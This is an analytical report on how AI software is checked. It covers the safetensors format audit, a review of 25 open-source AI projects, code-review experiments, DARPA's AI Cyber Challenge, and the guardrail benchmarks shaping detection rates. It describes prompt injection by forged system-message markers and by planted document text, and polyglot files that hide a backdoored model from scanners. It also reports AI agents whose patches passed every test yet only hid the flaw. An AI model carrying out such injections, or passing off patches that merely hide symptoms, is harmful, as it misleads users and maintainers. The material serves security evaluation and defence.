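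A safetensors file starts with a number that gives the length of its header. The header is written in JSON, a common format for structured data, and lists the model's tensors, the blocks of numbers that make up its weights. It gives the type and dimensions of each tensor and where each one starts and ends. The numbers follow the header. To load a file safely, the library has to check that the header is consistent with the data, and most of the ten findings concern checks that were missing or incomplete.

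The library didn't compare the positions in the header with the size of the file, so an attacker could add a second file at the end and the library would still accept the result. This made it possible to build a polyglot, a file that is valid in two formats at once. Dahlgren and colleagues built four, combining safetensors with PDF, ZIP and two other model formats. Their report is both a PDF and a ZIP archive that contains the four examples.

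A polyglot file can hold a harmless model in one format and a backdoored model in another, so different programs can load different models from it. A model file scanner could therefore approve the harmless model while the user's software loads the backdoored one.

Another flaw was in how the library calculated the space a tensor needs. It multiplied the tensor's dimensions by the size of each number, but the released version didn't check whether the result fitted in the fixed number of bits, usually 64, that computers use to store it. Suppose the header describes a tensor with 2^32 rows and 2^32 columns. The product is 2^64, which is one more than the largest number 64 bits can hold, so the stored result wraps around to zero. If the header also lists the tensor's size as zero, the two figures match and the library accepts the file. It then crashes when a program asks for part of the tensor.

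In a language such as C, mistakes like this can let an attacker read or overwrite other parts of memory. Rust normally stops the program instead, and the core library used none of the features that turn this protection off. This is probably much of the reason the auditors rated no finding as high, even though they judged the library's arithmetic and data handling weak.

Further findings came from gaps in the format's description. The JSON standards don't specify what a program should do when the same name appears twice. Hugging Face's library rejected such a file, Python's built-in reader kept the last entry, and a popular reader for the Go language kept the first. So two programs could load different weights from the same file even if both worked as designed. The auditors recommended that a future version of the format drop JSON and begin with a fixed signature and a version number.

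The library's tests executed more than 87% of its lines on average, which the auditors considered sufficient. But very few tests used bad input, so the code that should reject a malicious file was largely untested. A project that advertises its test coverage may have the same gap, because the percentage doesn't show whether the tests included hostile input.

The potentially most serious problem was in a script Hugging Face supplied to convert old PyTorch models to safetensors, not in the file format itself. The script used pickle to load the old file without restrictions, so converting a malicious model would have run the attacker's code. The auditors didn't know whether Hugging Face used the script on its own servers, or with what protection, so they left the severity undetermined.

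### What "resolved" meant, and how the owners used the report

| Finding | Severity | What Hugging Face did |
|---|---|---|
| The library doesn't check positions against the size of the file | Medium | Made it reject files with extra data at the end |
| Size calculations can overflow | Medium | Added a check |
| Few tests use hostile input | Medium | Added tests and input checks |
| A request for part of a tensor can reach outside it | Low | Added a check |
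| Programs may read unclear JSON differently | Low | Improved the documentation |
| Most Python dependencies have no minimum version | Low | Specified versions |
| The conversion script can run an attacker's code | Undetermined | Added a warning and a confirmation message |
| The library accepts empty tensors | Informational | Added a fix, then withdrew it |
| Saving can crash if the metadata doesn't convert to JSON | Informational | Removed the unchecked step |
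| The library accepts infinite and undefined numbers | Informational | Documented the behaviour |

Dahlgren and colleagues counted nine of the ten findings as resolved, all except the one about empty tensors. Hugging Face started rejecting empty tensors, but went back to accepting them after discovering that PyTorch and other libraries produce files that contain them. That was a reasonable choice for a finding with no immediate risk.

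In three of the nine resolved cases, Hugging Face changed what it told users and left the behaviour in place. Documentation was enough for the undefined numbers, which may be legitimate data. It does less for the JSON problem, because it helps only if the people who write other readers follow it. The conversion script could still run an attacker's code after the fix if the user clicked past a warning. Trail of Bits had suggested a warning as a short-term measure, and recommended restricting what the script could load or removing the script in the long term. The summary table marks both the script and the overflow as "Resolved", so it doesn't show that the script's risk remained.

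EleutherAI announced the result as proof that safetensors was safe and ready to become the default. Its post listed first among the important findings that the auditors had found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. This is accurate for loading a safetensors file, which is what the format was meant to make safe. But the auditors also reported that the conversion script could execute arbitrary code, which EleutherAI left out of its list. In their own summary, the auditors described "significant flaws" that could affect confidentiality, integrity or availability.

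The post also says that nobody can prove the absence of flaws, but its main conclusion, that safetensors was a better default than pickle, didn't require such proof. Pickle lets a file run an attacker's code by design. In a week of work, two skilled people looked for a way to do this through a safetensors file and found none, which was good evidence for choosing safetensors over pickle.

In response to the audit result, the owners planned to adopt safetensors in stages. Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library for running models, would first install safetensors automatically so that users could load files in the new format. A few months later, once enough people could read the format, Transformers would start saving in it by default. The owners expected Transformers' large user base to provide "the final testing step" before version 1.0. Ordinary users are good at finding files that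 fail to load, but they are unlikely to create a polyglot by accident.

### Four hours each for 25 AI projects

Korczynski and Korczynski of Ada Logics reviewed 25 open-source AI projects in late 2024 and early 2025. They chose projects for their popularity, activity and importance to people who build on language models. The projects include LangChain and LlamaIndex, which developers use to build applications; Ollama and llama.cpp, which run models on a user's own machine; the agent AutoGPT; and Safetensors. None of the 25 is a guardrail toolkit, gateway or model file scanner, so the results describe the software around such tools.

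The reviewers worked without consulting the projects, so the owners couldn't narrow the scope or hold back the results. The reviewers reported flaws to the owners in private and, to protect users, didn't say publicly which flaw belonged to which project. The published results cover 25 projects as a group, so someone who relies on Ollama can't tell from them how Ollama did.

Much of the review concerned working habits.

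| Practice or condition | Projects out of 25 |
|---|---|
| No static analysis for security | 19 |
| Static analysis on every change | 1 |
| Fuzz tests in the code, but not in continuous use | 2 |
| Dependencies with known flaws | 20 |
| At least 100 vulnerable dependencies | 5 |
| Automatic updates for dependencies | 11 |
| No security policy | 16 |
| Two independent approvals for every change, consistently | 0 |
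| Published vulnerabilities with CVE numbers in the previous two years | 13 |

The approvals matter because anyone can propose a change to an open project. The reviewers' standard was that two maintainers who hadn't worked on a change should approve it before it is merged. This is strict, and a team of two couldn't meet it, but many projects also merged changes that nobody had reviewed. In such a project, an attacker who takes over one maintainer's account may be able to insert malicious code without anyone else looking at it.

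The figure for dependencies probably overstates the danger. A program can depend on a library with a known flaw and never use the faulty part. In a few projects, most of the vulnerable dependencies were in example code that users were unlikely to deploy, although an attack on a developer who tries an example can still do harm. The safetensors auditors looked more narrowly at whether an attacker could exploit a dependency's flaw through safetensors, and found no such case among the versions they checked.

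Twelve projects had no published vulnerabilities from the previous two years. Korczynski and Korczynski looked for signs of earlier security work on these twelve and found none. A user who chose one of them over the other 13 because it had no published vulnerabilities might therefore have picked less secure software.

The reviewers also read each project's code for four hours, or 100 hours for all 25 projects. The safetensors audit alone took about 80 hours, assuming a 40-hour person-week. The reviewers looked for obvious and critical flaws, paying particular attention to OWASP's list of the ten main risks in applications that use language models, and found ten flaws specific to AI. This showed that such flaws were easy to find in popular projects, but it provides very little information about a project in which the reviewers found nothing.

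Several of the ten flaws were prompt injections with a familiar cause. One application joined messages from different sources into a single text and used markers to separate ordinary messages from system messages, which carry the developer's instructions. It didn't remove these markers from what users typed. An attacker could type the marker that ends an ordinary message, the marker that opens a system message, and then an instruction to talk the victim into sending money. The language model would receive that instruction as if the developer had written it. Auditors should check guardrails that prompt a language model for the same mistake.

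Two other flaws were in applications that downloaded material for prompts or training from outside servers and used it without checking that it was what they expected. Anyone who took over a server could replace the material. The reviewers found no project among the 25 that verified downloads with a signature, a provenance record or a checksum (a short code that changes if the file changes).

One finding is harder to classify. An application let users upload documents and ask a language model about them. The reviewers planted text in a file and got the model to give harmful health advice, ignore the user's other documents or contradict them. They couldn't trace this to a line of code, and they acknowledged that nobody had a way to separate harmful documents from harmless ones. If this counts as a vulnerability, nearly every application that lets a model read outside documents has one. The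 count of ten therefore depends partly on what the reviewers counted as a vulnerability.

Fuzzing produced more findings than reading the code did, though in only one project. The reviewers picked a project in a language without Rust's memory protection, wrote fuzz tests for it and connected them to OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that fuzzes open-source code continuously. The tests found nearly 50 bugs, at least ten of them relevant to security. Projects written in Python would probably yield fewer, since Python prevents most memory errors. But setting up the tests took little work compared with weeks of expert reading, and they continue to run on new versions.

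### Later versions, missed attacks and altered packages

An audit covers only the version of the code that the auditors examined. If a project later merges changes without review, as many of the 25 projects did, its current code can soon differ from the audited code in ways that nobody has examined. A user with an old audit report should check how much has changed since the audited version in the parts that handle keys or untrusted input.

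A second review can also find many new vulnerabilities. In 2026 Trail of Bits and OpenAI started Patch the Planet, a programme that searches open-source code with AI models. OpenAI says that security engineers check the findings before maintainers see them. One maintainer, quoted in Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*, reported nine new vulnerabilities after four days in a project that had an audit the year before. Trail of Bits chose this quotation to promote its own programme, so it isn't a typical result. The quotation also doesn't show whether the earlier auditors missed the nine vulnerabilities or programmers added them later. Without both lists of findings, nobody can apply the two-audit estimate.

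Code audits also rarely measure how well a tool detects attacks. Safetensors is designed so that loading a file won't execute code in it, and an auditor can check this by reading the loader. With a guardrail, an auditor can establish that a malformed message doesn't crash it and that it blocks messages its classifier flags, but not how often the classifier flags the messages it should. With a scanner like picklescan, an auditor might notice that a dangerous function is missing from the scanner's list, but would still need to test it on malicious files to estimate how many it misses.

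The release process is usually outside the scope as well. Trail of Bits examined the source code of safetensors, but the review's stated goals didn't include how Hugging Face builds the packages or who can upload them. Specifying dependency versions reduced the risk that an installation would pull in an old, vulnerable library. Korczynski and Korczynski studied approvals and dependencies, which affect what gets into a project's source. Neither review would have caught tampering with the finished package, as happened to LiteLLM. To rule that out, an auditor would have to rebuild the package from the reviewed commit and compare it with the one users download.

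## Experiments on how many flaws reviewers and machines find

Experimenters can measure the share of flaws that reviewers find, which an audit report can't show. They plant flaws in a program, or choose one whose flaws they already know, and count how many the reviewers find.

### Developers reading code

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of common types, such as SQL injection, which lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. None of the developers found all seven, and those with more experience were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so a long list of findings may partly reflect how readily a reviewer reports something as a flaw.

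*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) cites Edmundson and colleagues, who ran that experiment, for the view that manual review can be impractical because finding a vulnerability takes several reviewers. Its own experiment tested whether instructions help. Each of 150 developers reviewed 160 lines of Java code that registered users for a web service. The code had two flaws. When a database query failed, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected passwords with MD5, an old hash function that attackers can break quickly.

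The researchers gave one group no instructions about security. They told the other three groups to look for security problems, and gave two of those groups a checklist as well.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the weak hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 | 7 |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 | 25 |
| The same, with a general checklist of 22 items | 35 | 16 | 20 |
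| The same, with a checklist of 7 relevant items | 41 | 19 | 28 |

Telling developers to look for security problems raised the share who found the logged password from 3% to 46%, and the share who found the weak hash from 21% to about 62%. The paper's summary reports an eightfold improvement, but that figure compares odds, not percentages. The checklists made no significant difference, even the short one tailored to the code. Lack of knowledge is a likely reason. It was the most common explanation for missing the weak hash among developers without security instructions, and a question about weak algorithms doesn't help someone who thinks MD5 is secure. Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both flaws.

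If 46% of reviewers find a certain flaw, the chance that five randomly chosen ones all miss it is 0.54^5, or about 5%. At the 3% rate, a project would need about 100 reviewers to reduce that chance to about 5%. Volunteers who earned a five-dollar donation to charity may have tried less hard than paid auditors, but they had only 160 lines to read.

Most developers apparently don't look for security flaws unless someone asks them to. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked roughly 180 developers what they focus on when reviewing code, and only nine mentioned security. Once the researchers brought it up, 111 said they always consider it. One participant in *Less is More* who missed the weak hash said they would assume "some separate security assessment" took place. A project where many people approve one another's changes may therefore never have had a security review, because each of them thought it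 was someone else's job.

Asking reviewers to look for flaws isn't always enough, either. In an earlier experiment on code that failed to check its input properly, 60 participants couldn't find the flaw even after the researchers warned them it was there.

### How an AI system finds, proves and repairs a flaw

Few small projects can pay five skilled people to read their code, so automated review could matter more to them than to large companies. The most detailed account of how automated review works comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that DARPA ended in August 2025. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey), Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) examined the code and results of all seven finalists. Several of the researchers had competed, some on the winning team.

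Most of the systems searched for flaws in two ways at once. The first was fuzzing, with help from a language model. A fuzzer that changes inputs at random rarely produces a valid PDF file, for example, so the model read the source code, worked out the expected format and wrote a small program to generate suitable inputs. When the fuzzer stopped reaching new code, the model could write inputs aimed at the parts the fuzzer had missed.

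In the second method, language models and static analysis tools marked suspicious places in the code, and the system filtered the list. An AI agent then tried to construct an input that would reach one of these places and trigger the flaw. It could read the source, run the program and inspect it in a debugger. The fuzzer could then start from failed inputs that had nearly worked.

The competition accepted an input as proof of a flaw if it made the program crash or behave abnormally. Anyone can check this by running the program on the same input, whereas an expert may need hours to assess a written claim that a line of code looks dangerous.

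To repair the flaw, a language model read the crash report, looked for the cause and wrote a patch. The system then rebuilt the program, reran the input that had caused the crash and usually ran the project's own tests. If something failed, the model received the error and tried again.

### The AI Cyber Challenge final

The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source projects written in C and Java. They modelled most of these flaws on past vulnerabilities but wrote them specially for the competition, so that they wouldn't be in the language models' training data. The seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human help.

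According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the finalists' systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68% of the total, or 80% of those found). In the semifinal a year earlier, systems found 37% and repaired 25%. The finalists' systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18 of these, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the systems had patched 12.

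The 86% combines the results of seven systems, so a project that runs only one of them should expect a lower figure. Some failures had little to do with the systems' ability to find flaws. The second- and third-placed systems stopped making progress partway through, probably because one project, the network analyser Wireshark, needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled.

DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts the cost at about $152 per successful task. A task could be a proof, a patch, an assessment of someone else's report or a bundle of these, and if several teams succeeded on the same flaw, each success counted, so the cost per distinct flaw was much higher. The teams spent $359,000 in total on computing and language models and found 54 planted and 18 real flaws, which comes to about $5,000 per distinct flaw, not counting two years of development. That is still cheaper than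 weeks of expert time, and part of the money was spent on seven systems doing the same work.

Many of the planted flaws were not very hard to find. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing, without a language model, for up to six hours per test program and found 34 of the 63. The fuzzing found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow stricter rules. The competing systems found 22 flaws that the fuzzing missed. For 15 of these, the systems had information about which code had recently changed and could concentrate on it. A small team might therefore get the most from automated review by running it on every change.

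These results may not carry over to safety middleware, much of which is written in Python. The competition had no Python projects, and the organisers excluded five projects from the scoring because they lacked the test programs that fuzzers need. Only two of the 25 AI projects that Ada Logics reviewed had fuzz tests. Five of the seven systems in the competition used LiteLLM as a tool to send requests to language models.

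### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

The systems were less reliable at repairing flaws than at finding them. Zhang and colleagues gave two AI agents the triggering inputs and crash reports for all 63 planted flaws and asked for patches. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced 53 patches that passed every automatic check, but experts who read them found that 20 (38%) were wrong. The other, a simpler agent from the winning team, had 26 wrong patches out of 57.

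Some patches hid the symptom, as when agents stopped an endless loop by limiting the number of repetitions without correcting the mistake that caused it. Others closed one route to the flaw and left another open, or changed what the program did in ways its tests didn't cover. One patch to a library that unpacks archives rewrote certain links inside the archive when it should only have checked that they were safe. A maintainer who accepted such a patch because all tests passed might wrongly believe a flaw was gone.

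The better systems in the final checked their patches more, for example by running several inputs that trigger the flaw or by fuzzing the patched program. Even so, 16 to 21% of the patches from the two highest-scoring systems were wrong. The language model in the patching experiment dates from February 2025, so current models probably do better. Claude Code's patches cost $120 in model fees, and checking them took one person-week.

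### Frontier models on real software in 2026

By 2026, several companies were running much stronger models on real code. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) surveys the results up to early November. The survey is a preprint, and AI agents based on Anthropic's models did much of the reading and scoring, though two of the researchers reviewed every step of the capability ratings.

The share of AI systems' reports that turn out to be true has risen. In mid-2025, 72% of the 886 closed reports from XBOW, a commercial AI agent, were genuine. In 2026, independent firms confirmed 90.6% of the 1,752 findings they assessed from Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had released only to selected partners. A system using DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone can download, reached 94.5% on one company's code in October.

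These percentages measure precision, not how many flaws a system missed. A scanner that reports ten obvious flaws and overlooks ninety others has perfect precision. To measure the miss rate, researchers still need tests with known flaws, such as the AI Cyber Challenge, but the systems in that challenge used models that are now more than a year old.

Public records suggest that earlier reviewers missed many flaws. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 new CVE records from January to October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Where they could date the faulty code, serious flaws at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often from July to October as they had in 2025. Fewer than 3% of the 2026 records name an AI system as the finder. That share is a minimum because most records don't mention any tool, so nobody knows how much of the increase is due to AI.

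### Whether cheap scanning ends unaudited software

If anyone can scan a repository for a few thousand dollars or less, small teams have one less excuse for releasing software that nobody has checked. But users still have to judge what a clean result means, as they do with any other review.

The measured detection rates give a rough estimate of how much a review that finds nothing lowers the chance of a flaw. Suppose a tool is equally likely to have one serious flaw or none. At the detection rates for the password in the log file, a clean review lowers the chance of a flaw from 50% to 49% if the developer had no security instructions, and to 35% if the developer was told to look for security problems. The seven competition systems together missed 9 of 63 planted flaws, and at that rate a clean result lowers the chance to about 13%. This is a much larger reduction than one human reviewer provides,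 but it applies only to flaws like those the organisers planted.

Scanners also produce false reports, which someone has to separate from the real ones. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the systems had to judge whether 13 reports from static analysis tools described real flaws, and eight did. Of the systems that relied mainly on a language model to decide, one judged ten reports correctly and another nine, compared with the eight a system would have got right by calling every report real.

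Xalgorix, an open-source tool that uses AI agents to attack running applications, tries to solve this by making a second agent repeat each attack. Help Net Security's *Xalgorix* reports that the second agent starts without the first one's conversation history and treats its proof as untrusted. For example, a claim that an attacker can run a script in another user's browser is confirmed only if the script executes, not if its text merely appears on the page. If the language model reports a flaw as confirmed without having reproduced it, the program changes the verdict to inconclusive. The program discards a finding only if the second agent disproves it, and sends unresolved ones to a person.

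This is a sensible design, but outsiders can't tell how well it works. Krishna Kumar, the project's founder, said the team runs internal tests and has no plans yet to publish the results. In one test, the tool examines small applications with a known flaw alongside secure versions of the same feature, so the team can count false alarms. The team had also started, but not finished, a set of 104 public test cases. Even if the second agent removed every false alarm, it couldn't recover a flaw the first agent missed.

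**Design flaws.** Some serious flaws never cause a crash. For example, a guardrail might let every message through whenever its classifier takes too long to respond. The code runs as written, and whether this is a flaw depends on what the user expected. An AI reviewer might point it out, but no triggering input can settle whether it is a flaw. Xalgorix also leaves to human reviewers the flaws that need a second user account to test, such as one that shows a customer someone else's data.

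**Repairs.** Lbath and colleagues collected the results of several programmes that send AI-found flaws to outside maintainers.

| Programme | Reports | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Big Sleep, to October 2026 | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain, one of the seven finalists, to February 2026 | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| Anthropic, reports reviewed by an outside firm, to November 2026 | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
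| Patch the Planet, to November 2026 | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| XBOW, to June 2025 | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |
| Anthropic, reports sent directly, to November 2026 | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |

The programmes that sent few, carefully chosen reports did best. Their targets and the severity of their findings also differed, so the number of reports may not be the cause. Some of the unfixed reports may be false or very recent. In a long-running disclosure programme that the researchers examined, the median time for vendors to release a fix has been between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016. Repair rates were also low before language models. Only 26% of the flaws that an automated system reported in the Linux kernel were fixed within 90 days.

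Owners who scan their own code seem to do better. Three vendors reported many times more fixes than before. They chose when to scan and could assign their own programmers to the repairs, while a volunteer project may receive hundreds of reports it never asked for. The best scanners also aren't open to everyone. In July 2026 OpenAI published the code of Codex Security, a command-line tool for finding and fixing flaws. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security, but gates the scanner* that this code was only the outer part, and that the scanner itself remained available only to approved customers.

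Restrictions of this kind delay attackers by only a few months. GLM 5.3, which anyone can download, came out four months after Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's own test on browser flaws, GLM 5.3 built a complete attack in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview has also turned public browser fixes into working attacks within hours.

In Anderson's model, anything that speeds up the search equally for attackers and defenders gives neither an advantage if defenders immediately fix what they find. Many projects are far from meeting that condition, as the repair figures show. The public record doesn't yet show that attackers have gained from this. Lbath and colleagues found that the median time between the publication of a flaw and its listing as exploited has stayed between two and five days since 2022. They can't tell whether this is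 because defenders have kept up or because attackers have yet to use these AI models on a large scale.

Maintainers may also have less time to prepare a fix in private. Disclosure rules usually give them about 90 days, assuming nobody else will find the flaw in that time. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the private period ended. The Linux kernel's maintainers now ask people to treat any flaw found with a language model as already public.

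## Benchmark tests of guardrails

A guardrail benchmark is a collection of prompts that people have labelled as attacks or harmless requests. Testers send each prompt to the guardrail and compare its classification with the label to measure how many attacks it catches. The scores depend heavily on which prompts the testers choose. In published tests, the same guardrail has scored 91% on one set and 34% on another.

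### Two error rates and the base rate

The detection rate is the share of attacks that a guardrail flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. A user needs to know both, because a guardrail that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. Many guardrails give each text a score and flag it if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless requests, so a maker can improve either rate by worsening the other.

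Neither rate shows what share of the alarms are real, because that also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose an application receives 10,000 requests and 1% of them are attacks. A guardrail with a 95% detection rate catches 95 of the 100 attacks. If its false-alarm rate is 2%, it also flags 198 of the 9,900 harmless requests. That makes 293 alarms, of which only 95, or about 32%, are real. In general, if p is the share of requests that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

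share of alarms that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

| Share of requests that are attacks | Real alarms at a 2% false-alarm rate | Real alarms at a 0.2% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84% | 98% |
| 1% | 32% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 32% |

If 1% of inputs are attacks and a guardrail wrongly flags 2% of harmless inputs, catching every attack would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 32% to 34%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.2% would raise it to 83%.

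Benchmarks often contain about as many attacks as harmless prompts, which hides this problem. The guardrail in the example would have an F1 score of about 0.96 on such a test, but only about 0.48 on traffic with 1% attacks. False alarms also add up when an agent passes through many checks. If each check has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, a harmless task with 20 checks has a 33% chance of at least one.

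Zorz (2026), in *AI-Infra-Guard*, describes a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent that uses a language model to judge whether an agent's "skills" (add-on packages of instructions and code) look malicious. On 5,520 samples labelled by people, the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean skills that the scanner flags, ran from 1.20% to 18.67%, depending on the language model used. The share of flags that are false also depends on how common malicious skills are. If 1% of skills are malicious and the scanner catches 95% of them, about 95% of its flags will be false at the high end of that range, and more than half at the low end. Zorz concludes that at the high end, close to one flag in five wastes somebody's time, but that would be about right only if nearly half of all scanned skills were malicious.

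The scanner's makers ran this test themselves. Their paper, *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), lists building benchmarks among the jobs of the team that maintains the tool. This is normal for a software project, but outsiders would need to repeat the test with skills the team hadn't seen.

### Tests by makers and business partners

LlamaFirewall, Meta's open-source guardrail system for agents, has three parts. PromptGuard 2, a small classifier, scores incoming text for signs of an attack. AlignmentCheck uses a language model to check the agent's reasoning for departures from the user's request. CodeShield looks for insecure patterns in code that the agent writes.

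In 2025, Meta published results from its own tests on AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which an agent carries out simulated office tasks while reading material that contains planted instructions. Without protection, 17.6% of the attacks succeeded. PromptGuard 2 alone reduced this to 7.5%, and PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck together reduced it to 1.75%. The agent completed 47.7% of its tasks without protection and 42.7% with both tools, or about a tenth fewer. Reporting this drop makes Meta's result more useful than a detection rate alone. But Meta chose the benchmark and the settings, and the attacks came from a public collection.

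*Open GenAI Models Proven Secure for Enterprise Adoption, New Evaluation Shows*, a September 2025 press release from LatticeFlow AI, reports larger improvements. LatticeFlow, a Swiss company that sells assessments of AI systems, tested five open models with and without a filter on incoming prompts.

| Model | Security score without filter | Security score with filter |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.8% | 98.6% |
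| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 99.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 51.8% | 99.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 56.3% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 61.3% | 99.4% |

The release describes the test as a collaboration with SambaNova, which sells hardware and cloud services for running open models. SambaNova says the five models tested were the ones its cloud customers used most. Neither company says who paid. Both could gain from high scores, since SambaNova wants businesses to run open models and LatticeFlow AI wants them to buy assessments. The headline, "from 1.8% to 99.6%", combines the lowest unfiltered score, from DeepSeek R1, with the highest filtered score, from Qwen3-32B. The headline also claims that the filtered open models outperformed closed ones, but the release gives no scores for closed models.

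LatticeFlow AI's *Cybersecurity Guardrails Assessment Methodology* (2025) explains how the company calculates such scores. The attacks come from Tensor Trust, a public collection written by players of an online game. Without the filter, the score is the share of attacks that the language model resists. With the filter, the testers remove the model's own defensive instructions and send only the attack text to the filter, which should flag it. The second score therefore depends almost entirely on the filter rather than the model behind it, which probably explains why the five filtered scores are so close together.

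The methodology covers 15 guardrails, nine of them with open weights, and gives the settings for each. This is good practice, but the press release doesn't identify which guardrail produced the published scores. In the methodology's example, Qwen3-32B scores about 25% without a filter, less than half of the 56.3% in the release two months later. A different set-up could account for the difference, but LatticeFlow AI doesn't explain it.

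To measure false alarms, the testers used about 5,400 harmless prompts from public collections, covering conversation (some of it not in English), coding and tool calls. The guardrails in the published results let through more than 98% of them. The prompts are a reasonable sample of everyday requests, but they are less informative for a company whose staff or customers often ask about security, because their harmless requests look more like attacks.

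### Ten guardrails on public and new prompts

The Tensor Trust attacks had been public since 2023, so guardrail makers could have trained their models on them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) examined how much a guardrail's score depends on whether the prompts were already public. It tested ten public guardrail models, from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and others, on 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. Of these, 1,300 came from published collections and 145 were new.

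Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were correct. It scored 91.0% on the public prompts but only 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B dropped much less, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concludes that a guardrail's ability to handle new prompts should count for more than its overall accuracy.

However, the share of harmless prompts also differed, from about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts to only 10 of the 145 new ones. A filter that never blocked anything would therefore score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a drop of 31 points caused entirely by the mix of prompts.

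Young's figures allow separate estimates of the detection rates. The table gives ranges because the study doesn't report how many of the ten new harmless prompts each guardrail judged correctly.

| Guardrail | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Public attacks caught (estimate) | New attacks caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
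| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The drop is real and very large for the three guardrails with the highest public scores. Qwen3Guard caught about nine in ten public attacks but only about a third of the new ones. Almost all of Llama Guard 3 8B's reported 26-point drop comes from the different mix of prompts, because it caught only about a fifth of the attacks in both sets.

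A small drop on new prompts doesn't make a guardrail good, either, because a filter that guessed at random would show no drop at all. Granite Guardian 3.2 5B caught about half of the attacks in both sets and wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless prompts. In the example with 10,000 requests, it would catch about 50 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flag about 3,400 harmless requests.

Which guardrail is more accurate can also depend on the share of prompts that are attacks. The smaller Llama Guard 3 1B had an overall accuracy of 59.9%, compared with 48.4% for the 8B version, partly because about two thirds of the test prompts were attacks. The smaller version also wrongly flagged 36% of the harmless prompts, while the larger one wrongly flagged fewer than 3%. If only 1% of prompts were attacks, the larger version would be right about 97% of the time and the smaller one about 64%, even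 though the larger one would miss most of the attacks.

Two guardrails sometimes answered the prompt as a chatbot would instead of giving a verdict. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this in 13.6% of cases and Granite Guardian 3.2 5B in 11.1%, and some of the replies contained harmful material. Young considers this more dangerous than an ordinary miss. In most applications, though, only a program reads the guardrail's output, so the user would never see the text. The greater risk is probably that the program searches for the word "unsafe", doesn't find it and lets the request through.

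### Contamination or harder prompts

Contamination may be one reason for the large drops. A test is contaminated if the maker trained the guardrail on the test's prompts or close copies of them. The guardrail may then detect those prompts without having learned to detect similar attacks. This can happen without intent to cheat, because makers need thousands of example attacks and public collections are the easiest source.

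The other explanation is that the new prompts were harder. Most of the public attacks are openly harmful, while the intent behind many of the new ones is less obvious. The ten guardrails together were wrong 97% of the time on one group of 28 new prompts, which suggests that the group was difficult for nearly every guardrail, whatever it had been trained on. Some of the labels are also debatable, because the study counts it as an error when a guardrail allows the new set's borderline questions about subjects such as household safety.

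A few guardrails caught about the same share of attacks in both sets, so the new prompts weren't equally hard for every guardrail. But the guardrails with high public scores may have learned to recognise openly harmful language, which would help them with the public attacks even if they had never seen those exact prompts. Young acknowledges that the test can't prove contamination and puts the margin of error for the new set at about eight percentage points. That is far too small to explain Qwen3Guard's drop, but it makes the ranking on the new prompts uncertain.

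A better experiment would include new prompts written in the same style as the public ones. If a guardrail did much worse on the new prompts than on the public ones, contamination would be the likely cause. If it did worse only on the subtler prompts, their difficulty would be the better explanation. Outsiders often can't check for contamination themselves, because a guardrail with open weights doesn't necessarily come with open training data. Makers could publish that data or let testers search it.

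Which explanation is right may not matter much to a user, since either way a high score on old, obvious attacks is a poor predictor of how well a guardrail will handle other attacks.

### False alarms, disguised text and unfamiliar data

Young's new set had too few harmless prompts to measure false alarms. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) focused on false alarms. Shire and Kim tested three prompt-injection detectors that they had trained and four that others had published. Besides an ordinary test set, they used harmless prompts that discuss security, attacks with disguised text, and prompts on unfamiliar subjects or in unfamiliar formats.

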